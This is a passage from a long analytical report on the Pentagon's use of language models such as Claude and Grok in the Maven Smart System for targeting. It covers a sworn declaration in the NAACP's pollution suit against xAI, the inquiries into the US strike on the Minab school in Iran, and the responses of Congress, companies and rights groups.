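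The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the directive reprints, apply to the department's AI in general, including advisory software. They call for auditable methods and data sources and require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care," but they do not define "appropriate" either.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the new version allows AI a larger part in designating targets. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (Sputnik, 2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, adds that people initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A Joint Staff spokesperson replied that the changes came from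 years of study and drew on lessons from many situations. Both articles are second-hand accounts in translation, and one comes from a government hostile to the United States, so their exact wording deserves little weight.

Congress considered the gap in policy on advisory software in May and June. A House subcommittee drafted changes to the annual defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The draft would have the Pentagon update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. A chatbot that ranks targets would clearly fit that description. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.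 His comment supports the view that the existing directive does not cover such software. The draft would require rules on testing, human involvement and auditability, but the Pentagon would not have to suspend anything while it wrote them.

The text a Senate committee completed on 10 June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and reports that the committee added requirements for systems to allow human supervision and intervention and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. If these requirements applied to a chatbot's ranking, the prompt and answer would be easy to store, but the logic would be harder to record because the explanation an LLM gives for its ranking may not match what produced it.

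## The June 2026 court statement about Grok, and the move to AI agents

The fullest official statement about a language model in MSS came out of a lawsuit over air pollution. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued Elon Musk's company xAI over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which power data centres that run xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026), the plaintiffs said xAI had installed the turbines without the permits required by the Clean Air Act, and asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation. Dawn's *Musk’s Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals* (2026) reports that xAI said the rules do not apply because the turbines are temporary and mobile.

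On 6 May the plaintiffs asked the court to stop the turbines while the case went on. To protect xAI, the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) on 15 June, which asked the judge to let the United States join the case and to dismiss it. The department attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who had demonstrated MSS at a conference in March.

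### What Stanley stated under oath

Stanley wrote that the Pentagon had deployed the Grok Gov Model, a version of Grok for government, in MSS for missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", as C4ISRNET quotes him. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), an article for The Hill, quotes a longer list of functions, including military planning, writing reports, predicting supply needs, analysing enemy positions and managing personnel.

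Neither list mentions ranking targets, though "targeting" and "military planning" are broad enough to include it. Targeting covers everything from collecting satellite images to writing the daily tasking order, so a model that only summarised intelligence reports would also support it. C4ISRNET notes that Stanley did not elaborate on how operators used Grok in combat, and Common Dreams notes that he did not identify any of the targets. He confirmed that Grok was in the targeting software by June, but not that it had ever ranked or selected a target.

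Stanley also said that MSS users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. A token is a word or a piece of one, and he compared the daily total to 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages.

A month earlier, a Pentagon spokesperson had given a much larger number, about 20 billion tokens in a day at one point during the war, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Both numbers can be correct, because the larger one is a peak and may cover several networks.

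Neither number shows how much of the work concerned targets. If an officer asked for a ranking of 300 targets and each record were 500 words long, the prompt would be 150,000 words, or about 200,000 tokens by Stanley's ratio. Two billion tokens would be enough for 10,000 such rankings a day, or for 10,000 summaries of equally long documents unrelated to targets. Stanley's number also covers all MSS users, and the published quotations do not give Grok's share.

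### The sentence about 2,000 targets

Stanley gave his wartime example in a single sentence, which The Debrief (2026) quotes most fully. "To further illustrate the uses of the Grok Gov Model within DoW" (the Department of War), he said that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury". He called this "a testament to the greatly increased operational efficiency" that was "made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

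The subject of the main clause is therefore "MSS frontier workflows". Spill, a little-known news site, shortened this to "MSS workflows". Other accounts, including eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* and the government's own legal brief, changed it more.

| Account | What "enabled" the strikes |
|---|---|
| The Debrief | "MSS frontier workflows" |
| Spill | "MSS workflows" |
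| Dawn and eWeek | MSS |
| U.S. Department of Justice | Grok, through MSS |
| Common Dreams | The Grok Gov Model |
| Fields | The chatbot |

The change in the brief matters most, because the government was using the sentence to persuade a judge. Its lawyers began the quotation at "enabled" and supplied "Grok" as the subject. They thus credited Grok with the strikes, whereas Stanley credited workflows in MSS and then praised Grok for the efficiency.

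In AI, "frontier" usually refers to the most advanced general-purpose models, so a "frontier workflow" is probably a series of steps in MSS that uses such a model. The phrase does not identify which model. For example, a workflow for summarising intelligence reports could run on Claude one month and on Grok the next.

Some coverage went well beyond any version of the sentence. The Hill wrote in a headline that the chatbot was "used to launch thousands of missiles", and The Debrief wrote that Grok had fired them. Stanley wrote about munitions, which include bombs, and did not claim that Grok launched anything.

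The figure of 2,000 is also a poor measure of what the software did. It closely matches CENTCOM's count for the first 100 hours, so it is almost certainly the total for the whole campaign in that period, including targets that planners had chosen long before the war.

Stanley had already used a total in this way in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee on 14 May. He credited MSS and a Pentagon data system with enabling strikes on all 13,000 targets of the campaign, but named no language model. He also wrote that the software had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and then that it had cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. These may be different steps, but he did not explain which one now takes seconds.

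### Was it Claude or Grok?

Most of the other evidence suggests that MSS ran on Claude during those four days. The March press reports named Claude, and according to Dawn, the government had to acknowledge that month that forces were still using it in the war. Before the declaration became public, CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered the language-model functions of MSS "to date" and that it was unclear whose model would come next.

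In remarks that CSIS quotes, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had relied on one AI vendor. He said he could not quickly bring in others because connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work.

But Stanley was in a good position to know. According to CSIS, his office had managed the text-based functions of MSS since 2022, and these would include a language model. He was also under oath, which Michael does not seem to have been.

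One explanation is that the workflows stayed the same while the model behind them changed. Claude would have run them during the first strikes and Grok by June, and Stanley would have used their wartime record to illustrate a job that Grok now does. This would explain why he made the workflows the subject of the sentence, but it would also make his closing phrase misleading, since Grok could not have made possible an efficiency that came before it.

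Another possibility is that MSS already had both models, perhaps with Claude handling most requests and Grok doing something smaller, such as drafting reports. xAI had an agreement covering classified settings by early March, but Grok may not have been running in them yet. xAI has described making its models available to the Pentagon's three million staff at Impact Level 5, a security level for sensitive but unclassified information. That would not have put Grok on the top-secret network.

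Grok may also have arrived a few days into the war. Spill notes that Stanley gave no specific dates for its deployment, and his 96 hours need not be the first 96 of the war. Forces struck about 500 targets a day between 4 and 11 March, so four days at that rate would also total roughly 2,000. Between 12 and 28 March the average fell to about 310 a day, or about 1,250 over four days. Grok would therefore probably have had to be working in MSS by about 8 March, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account of how slow such work is.

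The most likely explanation seems to be that the model changed while the workflows stayed the same. This conflicts with only one loosely worded phrase, while an early role for Grok conflicts with both Michael's and CSIS's accounts. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the date Grok first processed a request in MSS.

It is less clear when Claude left. eWeek wrote in its report on the declaration that Claude had "previously powered" Maven, but Trump's six-month deadline for agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools ran to the end of August, so both models could have been in MSS when Stanley signed the declaration. Krumins and Ligon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic's challenge in a federal appeals court was still open in November.

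The model's identity matters to the question of ranking mainly because the Washington Post's two sources said, before anyone mentioned Grok, that "Maven, powered by Claude," had prioritised targets. Stanley's declaration neither supports nor contradicts them, because it does not discuss how anyone set priorities.

### What the government wanted from the court

The government had a strong interest in making Grok look important. It argued that the NAACP's suit threatened national security by cutting off power to an AI system the military needed, and its main evidence was Stanley's declaration.

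Parts of the declaration weaken the argument that Grok would be hard to replace. Stanley wrote that Grok was one of four proprietary models able to support national security work, and that xAI was one of three providers equipped to keep supporting critical operations on secret and top-secret networks, so by his count two other companies could do the same. CSIS lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, as the three companies with recent agreements for classified networks. If these are Stanley's three, the fourth model may well have been Claude, which the Pentagon was trying to remove.

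Stanley mainly warned that if xAI lost the power plant, it would have less capacity to train and develop later versions of Grok. That argument does not depend on what Grok did in the first days of the war, so the NAACP's lawyers had little reason to contest the sentence about 2,000 targets.

The judge did not need to examine Stanley's statement either. The U.S. Department of Justice told her that its reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case", because it claimed a right to end the suit whatever its reasons. The motion therefore depended on the meaning of the Clean Air Act and the powers of the president. The statement carries the weight of an oath, but no court has determined whether it is accurate.

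Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 19 October, ruling that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the NAACP. The government had tried to bypass her in September by appealing before she ruled, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), but the appeals court refused to halt the case.

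Four days after the ruling, the Justice Department filed a new complaint against the NAACP that again cited the military's use of Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI also told the appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. xAI's claim is weaker evidence than Stanley's declaration because the company is defending its power supply.

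On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that she found the NAACP had the right to sue. She has not decided whether the turbines break the law.

### From chatbots to agents

By the time Stanley signed his declaration, the Pentagon was already paying for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to other programs so that its output can start an action, such as a database search. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished. xAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was for "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", according to C4ISRNET.

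On 28 June, Defense One published *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026), which reported that concerns persisted about the power and governance of such agents. The headline describes an aim, so it is not evidence that commanders were using the tool, in Iran or anywhere else.

In the Pentagon official's example of 12 March, a person supplied the list and the chatbot ranked it. A tool that offers new target options also has to do some of the choosing. In a hypothetical case, a commander cancels a strike because civilians have arrived at the site, but two jets are already in the air. An agent could search the database for other targets within reach, remove any on the no-strike list, rank the rest and show the commander the top three. Commanders might want such a tool because changing the locked daily list by hand disrupts the rest of the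 plan.

The commander would then see none of the targets the agent had left out, and might have only minutes to check whether any of the three records was out of date.

Mistakes can also build up over steps. If an agent takes five steps and gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right about 77 percent of the time. If it gets a location wrong in the first step, its choice of aircraft in the fourth can look sensible but be based on that wrong location.

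Agents have one advantage for reviewers, which is that software can record the searches they actually make. An investigator could see, for example, that the agent never opened the no-strike list or that it used a two-year-old image. The record would still not show why the model ranked one target above another.

An agent could also keep working after an officer approves a target. It could take over much of what MSS users do at that stage by choosing the weapon, drafting the order, checking the damage and proposing a second strike. The officer's approval would then also cover the agent's choice of weapon, which the officer would not yet know.

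Officials have mostly described agents doing other work. Stanley told the House subcommittee that staff had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil. His examples were searching the US legal code and guidance on the law of armed conflict. He also mentioned Agentic Warfighting, a project with US European Command to improve decision-making and automate processes. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of AI use from the war, but a spokesperson said MSS can draft summaries and possible courses of action.

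The most recent account of such tools in the war is *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), published on 4 November. It reports that technical specialists built the apps during the fighting alongside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies and does not choose targets.

### A permanent place in the budget

The Pentagon had decided to keep MSS before most of this became public. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in a memo that the software would become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with a place in the defence budget. According to CSIS, he ordered officials to move its oversight to Stanley's office within 30 days. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan for connecting sensors and commanders across all its forces. The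 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a second system, the Joint Fires Network.

The change was still under way on 14 May, when Stanley described it to the House subcommittee. He seemed to have mixed feelings about programmes of record, writing in the same statement that they "are built for scale" but not for speed. He put the number of MSS users at more than 50,000, up from about 20,000 reported a year earlier. Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months would have brought it to about 80,000.

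Feinberg's decision gives the platform a permanent place but does not tie it to a particular language model. Michael has said that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model. If MSS offers several, two officers could ask for a ranking of the same list and get different rankings because their requests went to different models. Anyone later reconstructing why a target came first would need to know which model and version had produced the ranking.

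## What inquiries found about AI and the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once belonged to the base. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

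The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Its clearest statement on the record came in May, when Admiral Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties, "only one of them correlated with a U.S. strike," meaning Minab (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). According to Just Security, experts who studied pictures of missile fragments found the fragments consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to have.

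Articles about the strike often merge three claims about AI. The first is that US forces used AI in the campaign, which CENTCOM has confirmed on the record. The second is that MSS handled this target, for which the evidence comes from anonymous sources and mostly dates from September. The third is that an LLM recommended or ranked the school, and no published account includes evidence for that.

### How many people died

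Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 teachers, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Iranian officials put the total at 175 or more, according to The New York Times (2026). In March, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165.

Later counts are lower and more detailed. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The research group Airwars spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) puts the death toll at 157 to 168. A UN fact-finding mission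 also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Its figures match Airwars' exactly, so the two counts may not be independent.

The state media figure of 168 children may be a mislabelled total, since 168 is also the top of Airwars' range for all deaths. The pupils in the prosecutor's count were 73 boys and 47 girls, though many reports call the place a girls' school.

### The preliminary findings in March

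On 11 March the New York Times reported the first findings of the military's investigation, citing people briefed on it. Officers at CENTCOM had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets. The DIA had coded the school building as a military target. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

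Investigators also looked at whether an AI model or another data program was to blame. Officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. The paper added that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with MSS to identify points of interest. That sentence describes the campaign in general and does not connect Claude with the school.

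The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* appeared the same day and gave a less clear account. One person said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said there was an arms depot in the area but did not know whether the strike had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. A third recalled "some confusion" about why the building was on the list.

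The Post also wrote that MSS had identified the targets for Operation Epic Fury and ranked them by importance. That passage is about the campaign as a whole, though read literally it would include the school. A former senior defense official in the same article warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI had been involved. The official would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list, because the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

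A week later Albergotti reported that humans, not AI, were at fault. His sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike and sent anything odd for comparison by computer vision, but his sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that.

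Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software that compared old and new images, or searched the internet for the address, might well have found the school, but an LLM that received only the DIA's record would not have. He also wrote that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". That was a firm conclusion to reach on 18 March, when the formal investigation had just begun.

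### A record that nobody corrected

Satellites recorded most of the changes to the building over several years. The table draws on the March reports and two later summaries. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times article, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

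| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence went up between the school building and the base | The New York Times |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | The school got its own entrances | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area appeared on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2018 | A satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls | Erfan |
| 2019 | An analyst noted the changes | The Decoder |
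| February 2026 | The DIA's data still labelled the building as a military target | The New York Times |

The analyst made the 2019 note in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the note never reached commanders. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official database either. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

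The Decoder wrote in its headline that the military used AI to pick targets "but missed a note", which suggests that the AI overlooked the note. No source says that any AI could read the tool where the analyst wrote it. An LLM in MSS could not have seen a note in an unconnected tool any more than the commander could. The Decoder also states that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. This seems to combine the hundreds of suggestions the Post's sources described with the number of targets forces struck.

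Old imagery explains less about the strike than it first appears to. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the entrances and the pitch were all visible from above by then, so if the reported age is right, an attentive analyst could have recognised a school in the images on file.

Target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine, is meant to catch this kind of mistake by having analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify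 the intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

The US military made a similar mistake in 1999, long before it had chatbots, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were old, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

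### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and then approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

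This is a more serious failing than the one officials described in March. Staff who trust an old record may not know how old it is, but CNN's sources say the commanders had notice and went ahead.

The accounts do not name the platform, which could be MSS, where users manage targets, or the older database behind it. The warning also would not have needed a language model. CNN's report is therefore evidence that people overrode a safeguard, but it does not show that AI had recommended the school.

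The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, according to Cohen, it had completed the first two, which indicated that the United States had hit the school, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. In that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence.

A general from outside CENTCOM led a separate investigation, which included interviews with the people involved. The general reportedly submitted a version of the findings in April, but CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interview material, according to Cohen's sources. The sources thought the material could have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid another such mistake. A US official disputed part of this account and said that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took so long because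 the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. President Trump nonetheless blamed Iran in early March, but by June he was saying that "nobody did that on purpose."

### The report that Maven recommended the site

The strongest evidence that MSS handled this target comes from Bloomberg's September investigation, which relied on people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said military records still labelled the school as an IRGC site, and MSS then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted the software's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes,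 compared with hours in earlier wars.

Erfan adds that some of the staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. If so, "overreliance on AI" may mean that people relied on the software to check the record, which is a different complaint from saying that an LLM ranked the targets badly.

Neither summary attributes the recommendation to an LLM. "Recommended" could cover several things that MSS might do:

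- A search could return every building in the database with an IRGC naval label.
- A scoring formula could rate such sites highly because the Iranian navy was a priority for Trump.
- An LLM could read the records and write a list.

All three would have included the school, because all three would have started from the false label.

The phrase "on the first day" is the closest any of these accounts comes to describing ranking. A site the software proposes for the first day ranks above one it proposes for the second. But planners may have chosen the first-day sites themselves and used MSS to match them with missiles, and a reporter might still call the result a list of recommendations.

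If software did rank the school near the top, the ranking may have mattered even though the error came from the database. The provincial governor said missiles hit the school about an hour after the bombing began. The Post reported in March that the military was bringing in more analysts to vet targets. If the strike had been scheduled for the second week, one of those analysts might have opened the site's record and seen the football pitch.

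CNN's sources said there were warnings, while Bloomberg's said Maven had flagged nothing. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a different system, or if Maven displayed a general notice about old records without identifying a problem with this one. The notices might also have reached senior commanders but not the staff who expected the software to warn them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point is a fair response to criticism over the false label, but not to the complaint that staff trusted the software to find bad data, although poor training may have been more to blame for that than the program.

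The Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI, although Erfan's headline says that it "blames AI". A spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation, and the unnamed officials listed AI alongside old intelligence and missing staff.

By mid-October, the internal report had been nearly complete for months. Crust News cites a 15 October Bloomberg article in which people familiar with the matter said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published it or announced a release date. In July, Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

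### Human fault and the pace of the first day

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes points out that this was his own assessment rather than a finding. He is very probably right, since nobody has produced evidence that software ordered the strike. But his assessment does not cover whether that person had any indication that a school was there.

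The case for institutional fault is strong. The database was wrong for about ten years. An analyst noticed the error but recorded it in the wrong place, and later reviewers did not change the entry. None of this required AI, and most of it happened before MSS had a language model.

There is also good evidence that checks on targets failed because the operation moved too fast. Three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the pace and scale of the operation. Another person said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at CENTCOM. CNN's sources used the word "expediency", and Bloomberg's described hours of work shrinking to minutes.

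According to the Arms Control Association, some critics went further and blamed AI for civilian deaths across the campaign after news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities. No one can tell from the damage alone whether a bad recommendation, an old map or a missed aim point caused it.

The two explanations are compatible, because the mistake came from the database and haste removed the last good chance to find it. AI probably contributed to the haste by letting the military prepare so many targets so quickly, but commanders chose how many to strike on the first day. Most published accounts don't explain why the strike on this building could not have waited a day for a new image.

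### The loss of the civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had employed people to do this kind of checking. ProPublica recounts that Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, apologised after an American missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul in August 2021. In 2022 the department adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm. The specialists it hired studied who entered and left buildings, suggested smaller bombs where civilians lived nearby, and helped compile no-strike lists.

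More than 150 people once worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon and in commands around the world. About two dozen remained by August 2026, according to Fadel and Bowman. In March, an unnamed US official told NPR that CENTCOM had one staffer assigned to the work. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, says the CENTCOM team had shrunk from ten. Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

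These reports attribute the cuts to Hegseth. A ProPublica reporter told Fadel that Hegseth had polled the top commanders on three options: cutting the staff by 65 percent, keeping one small central office, or closing the programme. All the commanders opposed the cuts.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly carried out seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, when two senior officials proposed major changes to it. By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposals, but parts of the department had gone ahead anyway. They ended funding for a database on civilian harm, stopped holding steering meetings and lost or reassigned many of the staff. The inspector general warned in May that the department might no longer comply with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department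 needed a plan to ensure compliance.

It is unclear whether the specialists would have saved the school. At half an hour per target, ten people would have needed 50 hours each to check 1,000 targets, far more than they could have done in the last day before the war. The specialists could have helped more in the preceding months, by checking sites beside military bases or adding the school to the no-strike list. Tom Bowman, NPR's Pentagon reporter, said there "could be a connection" between the cuts and the strike, and the evidence supports little more than that.

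In August a proposal to bring the number back to about 70 was awaiting Hegseth's approval.

### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and, in doing so, had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military objective. American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information and a meeting. The State Department later said it did not consider the report credible.

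Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building, meaning that the missiles were aimed at that building and had not strayed from the base next door. The mission found that the United States was aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and struck it anyway, which it called recklessness and "beyond mere negligence", but it did not conclude that anyone knew they were killing schoolchildren.

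If accurate, CNN's account of the bypassed warnings would support that view, because someone who has read a notice that the intelligence is old can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk. In its quoted findings, the mission discusses verification and outdated intelligence and does not blame AI.

According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. None of the accounts from American officials mentions a commander. If the finding is right, somebody had recent information about the site as well as the old label, and the site may have ranked high because the commander could leave at any moment. That risk would also be the only published reason for not waiting. The Post's sources had called the target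 a factory or an arms depot, so after seven months of reporting it is still unclear what the planners thought they were hitting.

### What Central Command changed

By September CENTCOM had tightened its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Staff now do more to review and update planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. They also use more publicly available information to check for civilian activity around a site. Such a search could turn up material like the business listings that Reuters found.

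CENTCOM, the Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to MSS. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir said the aim was to catch errors "that human review missed". Erfan takes the update as a sign that the old version was at fault, but a company may add a safeguard after an accident that its product did not cause. Still, the new functions are close to what some of the staff reportedly thought Maven was already doing in February.

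Unlike ranking, such checks might have led someone to take the school off the list, but they have two limits. First, MSS cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who sees a warning in MSS still has to get the original record changed, or the next person to build a list from the database will start with the same error. Second, the software can only warn. Someone still has to recheck each target it flags, and a commander in a hurry can approve the target anyway, as CNN's sources said commanders did in February.

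A command could gain time for such rechecks by ranking fixed buildings with old images last until someone had looked at a new image. No such rule appears in the published summaries of CENTCOM's changes.

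## How Congress, companies, the military and rights groups responded

Members of Congress, companies and rights groups reacted to the Minab school strike, the Washington Post's report that software had prioritised targets, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hardly any of the response addressed the official's remark of 12 March, and ranking mostly came up in passing.

### Questions about the school in March

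On the day O'Donnell's article appeared, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and other members of Congress were pressing Hegseth on AI and the school. Common Dreams, in the headline of *Question for Hegseth* (2026), phrased their question as whether the military had relied on "AI targeting" for the bombing. The Pentagon's investigation could answer that, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings.

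Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), also from 12 March, responded to the New York Times' account of that investigation. Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the findings showed the military had broken the laws of war and could not excuse the strike as "a blameless mistake". The group asked Congress for a hearing on how the military tells civilians from combatants, including any role AI plays in determining targets. It also said commanders should not base targeting decisions "solely" on AI recommendations.

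That last demand would still allow the procedure the official described, because a commander who reads a chatbot's ranking and then approves each strike has not relied solely on the chatbot, even if he spends five seconds on each approval.

The Brennan Center wrote in an explainer published the same day that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to recommend hundreds of targets in Iran, locate them and prioritise them by importance. This closely matches what the Post's sources had said, so the explainer is a response to the Post's report and not to the official. Admiral Cooper had promised a day earlier that humans would always make the final decisions, which is the military's standard reassurance. The Brennan Center disputed it, arguing that a human decision can still be wrong if it rests on a persuasive but false analysis by a model.

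The Brennan Center asked Congress to make the Pentagon disclose how it uses AI, how much it spends on it and which failures it knows about. It also wanted mandatory testing before a system enters service and during use. Testing during use matters for a chatbot because a new model or a rewritten prompt can change its rankings after the first test.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, announced a bill in mid-March. It would require a person to decide "when and how" to launch autonomous weapons, bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, and leave nuclear decisions to the president. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, noted that these terms closely matched what Anthropic had wanted from the Pentagon. None of the bill's terms would apply to a chatbot that ranks targets for people to review.

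### What the companies' terms allow

The companies' dispute with the Pentagon began before the war. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which identify and fire on targets without human input.

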